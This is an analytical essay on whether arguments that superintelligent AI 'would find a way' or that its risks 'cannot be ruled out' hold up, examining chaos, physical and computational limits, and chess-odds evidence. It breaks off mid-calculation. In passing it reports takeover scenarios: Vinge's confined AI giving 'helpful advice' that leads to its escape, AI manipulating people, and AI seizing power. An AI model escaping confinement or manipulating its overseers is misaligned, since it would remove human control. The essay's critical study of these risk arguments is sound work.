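# How to weigh arguments that future AI could do anything, or that a risk from it cannot be ruled out

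## The two arguments and the terms needed to weigh them

Disputes about much more advanced AI often depend on what a superintelligence could do. A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who argue about such systems have to rely heavily on general reasoning, and two arguments recur. The unbounded-capability argument is that a much more advanced AI could achieve some outcome because its abilities have no relevant limit. The cannot-rule-out argument is that a risk deserves weight because nobody has shown that it will not happen. The two arguments often appear together, but they rest on different premises and fail in different ways.

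"A superintelligence would find a way" is a common reply when someone points to an obstacle, such as a locked-down data centre or the slowness of laboratory work, that they think would stop an AI from doing some harmful thing X. The person replying may mean that the system would be able to do X whatever stood in its path. That is a claim about the machine, and it commits them to a high probability that the obstacle fails. Or they may mean only that the other person has not shown that the obstacle will hold. That is a claim about what humans know, and someone can make it while still thinking that the obstacle will probably hold.

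### The unbounded-capability argument

With X standing for whatever outcome is in dispute, the premises are roughly these:

1. Future AI will far exceed humans in intelligence.
2. Greater intelligence brings greater power to achieve goals.
3. No relevant limit stands between that power and X.
4. So future AI could achieve X.

Katja Grace gives a typical form of the premise about power in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, which is that AI systems would have more access to power and resources than humans do, on average, because they would be far more intelligent. She states it as one step in a case that she then examines for gaps. The premise about limits more often goes unstated. In *The Power of Intelligence*, Heninger and Johnson observe that people tend to assume a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded". They dispute this assumption, but first they collect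 the reasons for it. One is that it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans were close to the maximum possible intelligence. Another is that AI already beats humans at some tasks, so it might beat them at almost all. A third is that a good enough mind could exploit the world's regularity anywhere if the world is as predictable as Pierre-Simon Laplace supposed in 1814, when he imagined an intellect that could compute the whole future from the present. Kevin Kelly goes further in his criticism, listing unlimited expansion of intelligence among five assumptions behind the takeover story for which he finds no evidence.

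The argument depends mostly on the premise about limits. The premise about power implies only that future AI will be more powerful by some unspecified amount, which may not be enough to do X. Anyone defending the conclusion therefore has to show that nothing blocks that particular X, and by then the general appeal to intelligence adds little. No single demonstration can cover every X, because proving a hard theorem, talking a guard into opening a door and sending a message faster than light are very different cases.

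The "could" in the conclusion also makes it weaker than a forecast that X *will* happen. That forecast needs the further premises that somebody builds the system, that it aims at X or at something that requires X, and that nobody stops it in time.

### The cannot-rule-out argument

This one is shorter, and it needs far less about AI:

1. X is consistent with everything we know.
2. X would be a catastrophe.
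3. So X deserves substantial weight.

Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an almost pure example of the argument that a risk cannot be ruled out, then criticises it. The argument is that because "we cannot confidently rule out" AI scenarios that lead to large amounts of suffering, thinking about the impacts of AI is "paramount" for altruists. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, gives a more careful version that includes a probability. He holds that superintelligence is a matter of time, and that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He then argues that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology "that we can't be confident humanity would survive" is a credible near-term risk that warrants urgent research and precautions. That 1% is the chance that such a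 technology arrives, which is a good deal weaker than a 1% chance of extinction.

The argument needs another premise to get from "consistent with everything we know" to "substantial". X can be consistent with what we know because we have studied it and found it feasible, or because we know almost nothing about it. The usual candidate for the missing premise is a principle of risk management that *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) defends: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. That seems right, but the principle still sets a minimum probability, so applying it requires an estimate of how probable the failure is. The fact that nobody has excluded the failure does not, by itself, supply that estimate.

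"Weight" is also ambiguous. It can mean how likely someone thinks a possibility is, how much it influences a decision, or how much attention it takes up.

### Where the arguments come from

One ingredient comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with setting out the basic argument for such an explosion. Among the premises above, though, Good's reasoning supports only the claim that AI will far exceed humans, not that its abilities will be unlimited.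 He also declined to speculate about how the later machines would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that modesty into a thesis. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", and he reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". This view leads easily to the cannot-rule-out argument, since someone who has no model of what happens after that point can rule out very little.

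The same paper contains an early version of "it would find a way". Vinge, arguing against a proposal to confine superhuman machines, asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could produce "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. This confident claim concerns a "weakly superhuman" mind, a human-like mind running fast, which we can reason about from our own case. He thought a "strongly superhuman" mind would differ in kind, and found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. The distinction partly resolves the apparent conflict between his claim and throwing away all models.

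The most quoted line is Arthur C. Clarke's third law, published in 1968: "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". It means that people who meet a technology far beyond their own cannot tell it from magic, and it does not follow that the technology can do whatever magic does in stories. Clarke's first law, from 1962, is closer to the cannot-rule-out argument. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. The forum post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* grants that no intelligence overrides the laws of physics, then describes how Trevor Rainbolt correctly guessed that a photograph of nothing but blue sky came from Indonesia. That is a good reason to distrust one's own sense of what looks impossible, whatever X is, but it does not show how achievable a particular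 X is.

The most prominent recent statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They expect a superintelligence to win any conflict with humanity, partly by using "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible" (quoted in Quirk, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*). In the book's online supplement, under *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but add that a superhuman reasoner looks for alternative pathways "and is adept at finding them".

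They deny that the limits of intelligence lie close to the human range, but they do not claim that intelligence is unlimited. Elsewhere in the supplement, answering *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they accept that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus and that gains in intelligence may not always turn directly into gains in power. This is the sensible form of the argument, because it requires only that no limit prevents the particular outcome.

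The book, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong forum's *Book Review*, defines superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes every human at nearly all kinds of prediction and steering, but only where there is "room to substantially improve over human performance". That leaves open how much room there is. The supplement's entry *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) goes further. It assumes that individuals and real-world groups of humans are "completely unable to compete" with a superintelligence in any practically important domain, and refers the reader to a later chapter for the reasons. Anyone who adopts that second definition has already assumed part of the conclusion. This report defines superintelligence as a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which leaves open whether it would win a war or even a court case.

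Both arguments can appear in one document. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk from the same year as the book, has a section headed "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities". On timing, it says it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two. It also reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction, without an aggressive policy response, upward of 90%. A reader should look for the positive reasons behind that number, because a failure to rule extinction out cannot support it.

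A critic can also reject one argument and keep the other. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds the book's case unproven, partly because "intelligence is not the same as power". He still ends by saying that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### A vivid scenario and a probable one

How much someone thinks about a possibility is a poor guide to how probable they think it is. Wulfsohn (2018) describes an example from his own thinking in *The tyranny of the god scenario*. His "god scenario" was the sudden arrival, probably within a few decades, of a superintelligent machine with complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have given it a probability "certainly much less than 50%", but it still dominated his thinking. Alternatives such as slow progress, or humans keeping direct control, felt much less real to him, and he acknowledged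 them without taking them seriously.

He traces the pull to several things, including a taste for science fiction, the high value he places on intelligence, an engaging blog post and a professional habit of worrying about improbable but serious threats. He also remembers being surprised at his "inability to rule out any of its key components". The cannot-rule-out argument had held his attention without raising his estimate above even odds. Wulfsohn believes a major factor in freeing him from the pull was research on AI safety as a global public good, which made him think concretely about other scenarios until they too felt real. He does not report finding a refutation.

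Wulfsohn is describing only his own experience, and he says he has no basis for concluding that the effect has caused errors across the field. But Heninger and Johnson cite him when they remark that the possibility of superintelligence probably takes up too much of our thinking. Wulfsohn could set aside the scenario's pull when asked for a probability, but it still shaped which ideas he had and what he felt like working on.

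### Credences and how an argument should move them

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prior is their credence before considering a given piece of evidence or argument. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by dividing its probability if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. For example, a test result that would appear 50% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 divided by 0.05, or 10.

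Bayes' rule connects the three, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts with a credence of 1% in X, which is odds of 1 to 99. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the credence at 1%, however eloquent it is. An argument with a ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 99, which is a credence of 10/109, or about 9%. Reaching even odds from 1% would take a ratio of 99. The prior matters as much as the ratio. Someone who started at 0.1% would end near 1% after hearing the argument that took the first person to 9%.

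An argument can be evidence for X even though it brings no new observation. The practical test is whether people could have made the argument just as easily if X were false. "Future AI might use physics that we do not know about" can be offered in support of any X, true or false, so hearing it should barely change one's credence in any particular X. An argument that identifies a mechanism, and that would have failed when checked if X were false, can have a likelihood ratio well above 1.

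The rule also gives a reason not to rule things out entirely. A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times any ratio is zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any arose. But any credence above zero meets this requirement, even one in a trillion.

### Two kinds of possibility, and two kinds of test

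"Possible" has two senses here. A claim is epistemically possible if it is consistent with everything we know. An outcome is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Something can easily be possible in one sense but not the other. For a seventeenth-century alchemist, it was epistemically possible that some chemical treatment would turn lead into gold, though it is physically impossible for any chemical treatment to do so.

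The unbounded-capability argument requires physical possibility and a system able to make use of it, while the cannot-rule-out argument requires only epistemic possibility. A writer can easily shift from one kind of possibility to the other without noticing. The explainer *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* begins with the claim that the laws of physics are the only hard limit on a superintelligence. It then adds that a superintelligence might do things we now believe impossible, because our understanding of those laws has changed before, as when relativity replaced Newtonian gravity. This addition shifts from what nature permits to gaps in human knowledge, and it gives no reason to think that any particular thing we now believe impossible is really possible.

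So the two arguments need different tests. Testing the unbounded-capability argument means choosing a definite X and asking for evidence on each premise. If someone gives the first premise a credence of 0.9, the second 0.8 given the first, and the premise about limits 0.5 given both, the argument supports a credence of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36, in its conclusion. Their overall credence may be higher if there are other routes to X. Evidence of a limit that blocks X, or of obstacles that more intelligence does not remove, counts directly against the argument.

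The cannot-rule-out argument will usually survive that treatment, because its defender never claimed that X was likely. Pointing out that nobody has shown an AI can do X is a good objection to someone who said it would find a way, but not to someone who said only that we cannot be sure it won't, because that person already agrees. The useful questions for someone making this second argument are what probability they attach to X, what that number is based on, and which decision it is supposed to change.

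## What it means to call a capability unbounded

The unbounded-capability argument depends on the premise that no relevant limit would stop a superintelligence from doing X. That premise is hard to test because people use "unbounded" to mean that there is no limit, that the limit is far above anything humans can do, or that nobody knows where the limit is. All three claims seem like reasons not to predict that a superintelligence would fail, so it is easy to defend one of them and then draw a conclusion from another.

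### No limit, a distant limit, an unknown limit

Nothing made of matter can have unlimited capability. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) points out that any physical agent has a finite memory, computes at a finite rate and exchanges information with its surroundings through a channel of finite capacity. An agent without those limits would need infinite energy and size. Few people who worry about AI would disagree. AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit*, an explainer by a group of specialists and volunteers, acknowledges that an advanced system "wouldn't be infinitely intelligent, or capable of solving any problem". It predicts only that the system would hugely outperform us in many important fields, such as engineering, military strategy and persuasion.

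Infinities appear in mathematical models of AI progress and are easy to misread. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI's capability to become infinite. But his paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that some measures of capability could go to infinity harmlessly. One is how long a system works, on average, between mistakes. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9% it makes one in 1,000. At 100% the average run between mistakes is infinite, but this means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

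The argument needs only that the limit for the particular task in dispute be above the level that X requires. How distant that limit must be depends on the task. Talking a guard into opening a door may take no more skill than a good con artist already has, so the limit there hardly has to be distant. But forecasting the weather over one town, hour by hour, for a week next March may take more foresight than any system could have.

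Defenders of unbounded capability usually establish something more general. "How smart could a superintelligence get?", an entry in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors with neurons. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, at least ten million times as often as even the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand sequential transistor operations to reproduce one neural spike, a machine on 2025 hardware could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. This is a good argument that human brains are nowhere near the limit for speed of thought. It gives much less support to AISafety.info's broader claim that a superintelligence could do "anything that we can imagine humanity doing (and more)", because speed helps a great deal with some tasks and not at all with others.

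Often the only argument left for calling the capability itself unbounded is that nobody knows where its limit lies. This is another version of the argument that a possibility cannot be ruled out, and it gives no reason to expect a high limit, since the limit may turn out to be just above human performance.

### Ceilings and headroom

A ceiling is the best performance any system could reach at a task. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. The ceiling and the headroom both vary from task to task.

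*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two ways for headroom to be small. The task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly. A careful adult can always avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw with them. Or the task may be so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it very well, which the paper calls a low ceiling. Ord adds the case of unbalanced games. A flawless chess player with only a king left will lose to a competent amateur who still has a queen.

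An AI could face low ceilings on some tasks and still have enormous room to improve on others. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, arguing that the post had merged two separate questions. The reader's example was an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, working together at a hundred times human speed with trillions of robot bodies. That system would not be omniscient, but it would be far more capable than any human organisation. The objection seems right. Someone who proves a low ceiling for one task still has to show that the capability in dispute depends on that task.

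### Why chaos makes for low ceilings

The best-understood low ceilings on capability come from chaos. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially, so most of what an observer knew at the start soon becomes useless for predicting it. Heninger (2023) works through a simple example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*.

Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and neighbouring disks are at least L = 5 cm apart. A ball bounces between them without losing speed. Now take two possible paths for the ball that start out parallel, separated by a tiny distance d₀. They strike the curved side of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The two directions differ by an angle of at least d₀/R, and reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave the disk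 at an angle of at least 2d₀/R to each other. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

d₁ = (2L/R) × d₀ = 5 × d₀

Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least five, so after N bounces it is at least 5ᴺ × d₀. If the initial uncertainty d₀ is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. Thinking harder does not help, because the rules are simple geometry and the player lacks information about where the ball started.

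The same formula gives the number of bounces that a player can predict. If D is the largest error that the player can tolerate, then

N = log(D/d₀) / log 5

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely therefore makes about four more bounces predictable (log 1000 / log 5 = 4.3). Someone who can measure it to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Reaching Heninger's ceiling of 12 takes a millionfold improvement on that precision.

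Heninger stops at the width of an atom on the grounds that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids anything finer. This part of the argument is weaker, because a rough calculation puts the quantum limit for an 80-gram ball moving at about a metre a second nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The width of an atom is still a sensible practical limit, since the ball and the disks are made of atoms that are always jiggling. The correction also makes little difference, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces, for a ceiling of 22.

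In every chaotic system, the length of time a forecast stays useful depends on a logarithm. If errors grow in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a rate that depends on the system, that length of time is (1/λ) × ln(D/d₀), where d₀ is the initial error and D is the largest error the forecast can tolerate. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when their forecasts are worse than a guess from the historical climate. Forecasts over shorter periods have kept improving, at what looks like a steady linear rate. They guess that the rate is linear because computing power and the difficulty of improving forecasts have both grown exponentially.

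Some things remain predictable even beyond that horizon. We can't predict whether it will rain in Madrid on a given afternoon next July, but we can predict that the month will probably be dry. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such statistics better than we do. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. This is more speculative than the pinball case, because single neurons can behave chaotically but nobody has settled how much this affects a person's behaviour.

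### Limits from physics

Other limits apply to any thinking machine, whatever its task. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, set a very high bar for superintelligence. Their system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They still describe it as neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list the physical limits that would constrain it. One is Landauer's limit, the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give it as

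E ≥ k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The table below shows roughly how far four of these limits are above the human brain. It assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, that each passes a signal a hundred times a second, and that the brain runs on 20 watts. The assumed signal rate is high, since most neurons fire far less often.

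| Limit | What physics allows | Human brain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of signals (speed of light) | 300,000 km per second | 0.1 km per second | 3 million times |
| Energy per operation (Landauer) | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per signal | 700,000 times |
| Rate of computation (Bremermann) | 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram | 10¹⁶ signals per second | about 10³⁴ times |
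| Information in a brain-sized object (Bekenstein) | 10⁴² bits | 10¹⁵ bits | about 10²⁷ times |

A bit and a neural signal are different things, so only the rough size of each gap is informative. But the gaps are so large that these limits rule out very little of what people argue about. A machine would be constrained by the capacity of its power supply, memory and data links well before it reached these limits. Jafari and colleagues use those capacities to calculate practical caps on how fast an AI could improve.

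Two of the limits in the DeepMind report are much closer to everyday life. The first is that the physical world runs in real time. If nobody can simulate an experiment accurately enough, it has to be run, and a culture that needs a week to grow will take a week no matter who is waiting for it. The second is that moving and assembling matter takes time, energy and materials. There is no general figure for the room for improvement, because it depends on how much of a project's delay comes from nature and how much from slow or disorganised people.

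*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that the supply of reliable information for making accurate predictions is limited, and that getting more requires taking measurements with instruments and robots as well as computers. That seems right, and it counts against the idea that a mind could work everything out by reasoning alone. The paper then concludes that no independent AI could acquire the information on its own, however great its computing power. This does not follow if the AI can operate the instruments itself or pay people to do so.

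### Hard problems and impossible ones

Some problems are hard because of the amount of computation they require. In 3-SAT, a standard example, the task is to decide whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. A computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more variables this way in the same time, by the same arithmetic as in the pinball example. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that results of this kind are a firmer basis than intuitions about "intelligence" for judging what AI can and cannot do.

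One trouble with this proposal is that many of the best-known limits are conjectures. Computer scientists widely assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, until an internal research model at the AI company Anthropic disproved it in October 2026. The model found an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, and the result now has a machine-checked proof. OpenAI independently disproved the hypothesis at about the same time. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, nobody knows a method for 3-SAT whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n, so whether P equals NP is still unsettled. The new algorithm also need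 not speed up any practical problem, since the theorem concerns growth as n becomes very large. But anyone who had named the hypothesis as a limit on even a superintelligence was wrong, and an AI far short of superintelligence showed this.

The other limitation of hardness results is that they usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives examples of how much easier problems can be in practice. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a famously hard problem, yet people have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would not have to solve every hard problem quickly to defeat humanity and would "merely need to be smarter than us". Humans face the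 same hard problems with worse shortcuts, so an AI that could solve few of them exactly could still find much better approximate solutions than we do.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes a little too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. Modern encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard for typical keys as well as for the worst ones, so a plan that requires breaking a well-chosen cipher by calculation alone faces a serious obstacle. Many real break-ins bypass the cipher, though, by stealing the key or exploiting a bug.

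Other limits are proven and permanent. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some truths unprovable. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines incompleteness with chaos and argues that an algorithmic agent has no universal way to verify how far ahead it can predict. These limits would apply to a superintelligence as much as to us, so it would have no advantage at handling every case, but it could be far better at handling the cases that come up. For example, a checker that fails on some contrived programs may still work on nearly all the software that people use.

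### AIXI, the ideal agent

Genewein and colleagues also describe a theoretical upper bound on intelligence as a whole. It is an idealised agent called AIXI, which Marcus Hutter, one of the report's authors, devised. AIXI begins with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It revises the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a measure of intelligence to match:

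score of an agent = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simpler environments count for more. No agent can score higher than AIXI.

This is a real upper bound, but only on average performance, so a specialised system may do better than AIXI at a particular task. No computer could ever run AIXI. Programs can approximate it, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing computing power for each steady gain. The score is uncomputable too, so no one can say how many times more intelligent than a human AIXI is. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that performance averaged over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure, since we live in only one of them.

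AIXI is more useful as a thought experiment, since it shows which limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. It could do no better than a draw at tic-tac-toe against a careful opponent. If its camera located the pinball to the width of an atom, it would lose track of the ball after about 12 bounces. It would also have to learn from evidence, and it would still make some mistakes while learning, though fewer on average than any other agent.

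### Where a real system would stop

A ceiling is the best that anything could do, and an actual AI may level off far below it. Ord lists several limits that could stop progress when AI systems build better AI systems. The highest is the limit of intelligence, where even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. Before reaching that limit, the systems may run out of resources, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and expanding beyond it is slow. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. Training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills. The process may also stall early because of some limitation in the AI that started it. Ord warns that people sometimes assume self-improvement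 would stop only at the highest of these limits, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational.

Speed has a limit as well. Ord describes a toy model from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in which computers double in speed after two years and then do the research for the next doubling themselves, in half the time. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero length fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Real rounds involve training runs and chip factories, so they very probably have some minimum length.

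A minimum time for each round of improvement would rule out infinite growth in a finite time, but that may not be very reassuring. If each round took at least a week, there could be at most 52 in a year. If each round doubled some measure of capability, that measure could still grow in a year by a factor of 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion.

### Predicting and steering

The main reply to arguments from chaos is that an agent can often steer what it cannot predict. Heninger's account of pinball already includes an example. Professional players cannot predict a long series of bounces between the disks, so they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and brings it back, and avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Commenters on LessWrong made the same point about the weather, which people deal with largely by preparing for whatever comes. One added that a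 sensible user would ask a superintelligent adviser for plans that do not depend on predictions it cannot make.

Feedback greatly reduces the precision needed to keep the ball in play. Suppose a player could locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it accurately back on course. The error would grow fivefold, to half a millimetre, before the next correction, and never get any bigger. The player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely with measurements a million times coarser than the width of an atom. This works because the player can collect information after each bounce, rather than needing it all at the start as a prediction of 12 bounces would.

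Chaos can even make a system easier to steer. One commenter suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", because their sensitivity to small changes, which makes them hard to forecast, also lets a tiny push have a large effect later. The mathematician John von Neumann had a similar hope. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase, in which von Neumann expects to predict all stable processes and says "all processes that are unstable we shall control". This is still only a hope, since nobody controls the weather yet.

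An agent can also remove a hard problem by changing the system. A pendulum balanced upright falls at the slightest disturbance, but vibrating its pivot up and down fast enough keeps it upright without anyone measuring anything. Warehouse owners put lines or barcodes on the floor so that their robots always know where they are. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* applies the idea to hurricanes. To limit the damage, someone could try to disrupt the warm air before a storm forms, steer the storm later, or keep people out of its path. The first two are far beyond our current abilities, but evacuation already works with a few days' warning.

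Steering a chaotic system requires continuing access, because the system drifts off course once the corrections stop, and the corrections must arrive faster than the errors grow. Other people may also be steering it. One commenter noted that defenders who can observe and react more quickly may cancel out a much cleverer opponent's interventions, and that they can make themselves hard to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers. The same commenter considered an AI that could influence a person only through constant contact, because the person's mind was too chaotic for the effect to last. A nature retreat would then be enough to undo the influence. The commenter called this premise "a big if", and human con artists can manipulate people without predicting their every thought.

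A limit on prediction therefore does not limit control equally, which some writers have overlooked. Vallati (2020), writing in The Conversation, argues that "there is no risk of a runaway AI" because the universe is ultimately chaotic, so any growing intelligence must reach a point where its predictions stop improving. Even if that point exists, it could lie far above human ability, and an AI that had reached it could keep gaining power by steering. Humans also faced this chaos and still took over most of the planet, which the argument would have ruled out.

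### What the bounds exclude

On our best understanding, no AI will send a message faster than light, beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe, or write a program that can tell whether any given program will halt. Chaos also rules out a kind of plan common in fiction, in which a mastermind sets events in motion and then leaves them alone. Suppose an AI had to bring about a particular election result ten years later by saying one sentence to a stranger, with no further contact with the world. It would have to foresee a long chain of accidents in detail, and more intelligence would add very little foresight. According to *The Structure of Opacity*, a superintelligence could still see somewhat further ahead, attach accurate probabilities to what it could not foresee, and find interventions that work across many possible futures.

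The known limits do not exclude most of the outcomes people argue about. Genewein and colleagues admit that their list of limits does not easily show whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain. The same is true of seizing political power or designing a dangerous pathogen. No known law of nature forbids either, and whoever attempted them could check the results at each stage and adjust.

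For these outcomes, a general statement such as "even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics" has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A calculation about one step of a proposed route to X can be much more informative. Suppose the step depends on forecasting a chaotic process for a month, and errors grow tenfold every day. The initial measurement must then be accurate to about one part in 10³⁰. But an accuracy of a few per cent may be enough if the AI can measure again and correct course every day.

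## How much an advantage in intelligence buys

No law of physics stops an AI from building a profitable company or talking a government into a bad treaty, but that leaves open how much intelligence would help with either. The second premise of the unbounded-capability argument addresses this by claiming that greater intelligence brings greater power to achieve goals. Almost everyone accepts this in some form, but people disagree about how much power a given amount of extra intelligence brings, and the answer varies greatly between goals.

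### Returns to intelligence

The returns to intelligence are the gain in results per gain in ability:

returns to intelligence = gain in results ÷ gain in ability

Intelligence can have what economists call diminishing returns. A farmer who hires a second worker may nearly double the harvest, but the twentieth worker adds very little because there is not enough land to go round. The benefits of intelligence can likewise be limited by a lack of data, time for experiments, or physical resources such as laboratories, chips and money. A doctor, for example, cannot use a symptom that nobody has mentioned. Many plans also need the consent of others, such as banks, regulators or voters. And opponents may have AI of their own, in which case a better model may only keep its owner level with them.

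Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which four go on thinking and six on waiting for experiments. If an AI does the thinking s times faster, the project takes

4/s + 6 years

If a project takes four years of thinking and six years of experiments, thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 6.4 years. Any further speed-up, even an infinite one, can save only another 0.4 years. But a more intelligent system might also choose better experiments and need only half as many, which would cut the six years to three. A lot therefore depends on whether intelligence can replace the scarce input, in this case experiments, or can only make use of it.

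### Chess with pieces missing

Chess is one of the few areas where we can measure how well skill makes up for a lack of resources. In a game at "odds", the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing. A knight is worth about three pawns, a rook about five and a queen about nine. A grandmaster who is a knight ahead of another grandmaster should nearly always win.

Versions of the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero trained to play at odds have played strong humans online and over the board. The results below come from McShane's *Man and machine* (2025), two of the project's own reports (Leela Chess Zero, 2025, and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025), and the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. A time limit of 3+2 means each player gets three minutes plus two seconds per move.

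| Engine starts without | Human opponent | Time limit | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, then world no. 2 | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Won by 14 points to 2 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | 3+2 | 6 wins, 4 draws, 0 losses |
| A knight | Awonder Liang | Longer | 0 wins, 3 draws, 1 loss |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 60+30 | Lost the match |
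| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

When games last only a few minutes, the chess engine can start without one of its knights and still beat almost anyone alive. With an hour to play, Benjamin beat it overall, although the engine scored evenly in the games it started without its king's side knight.

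The rook games allow a rough calculation. Chess ratings predict a player's share of the points from the rating difference d:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

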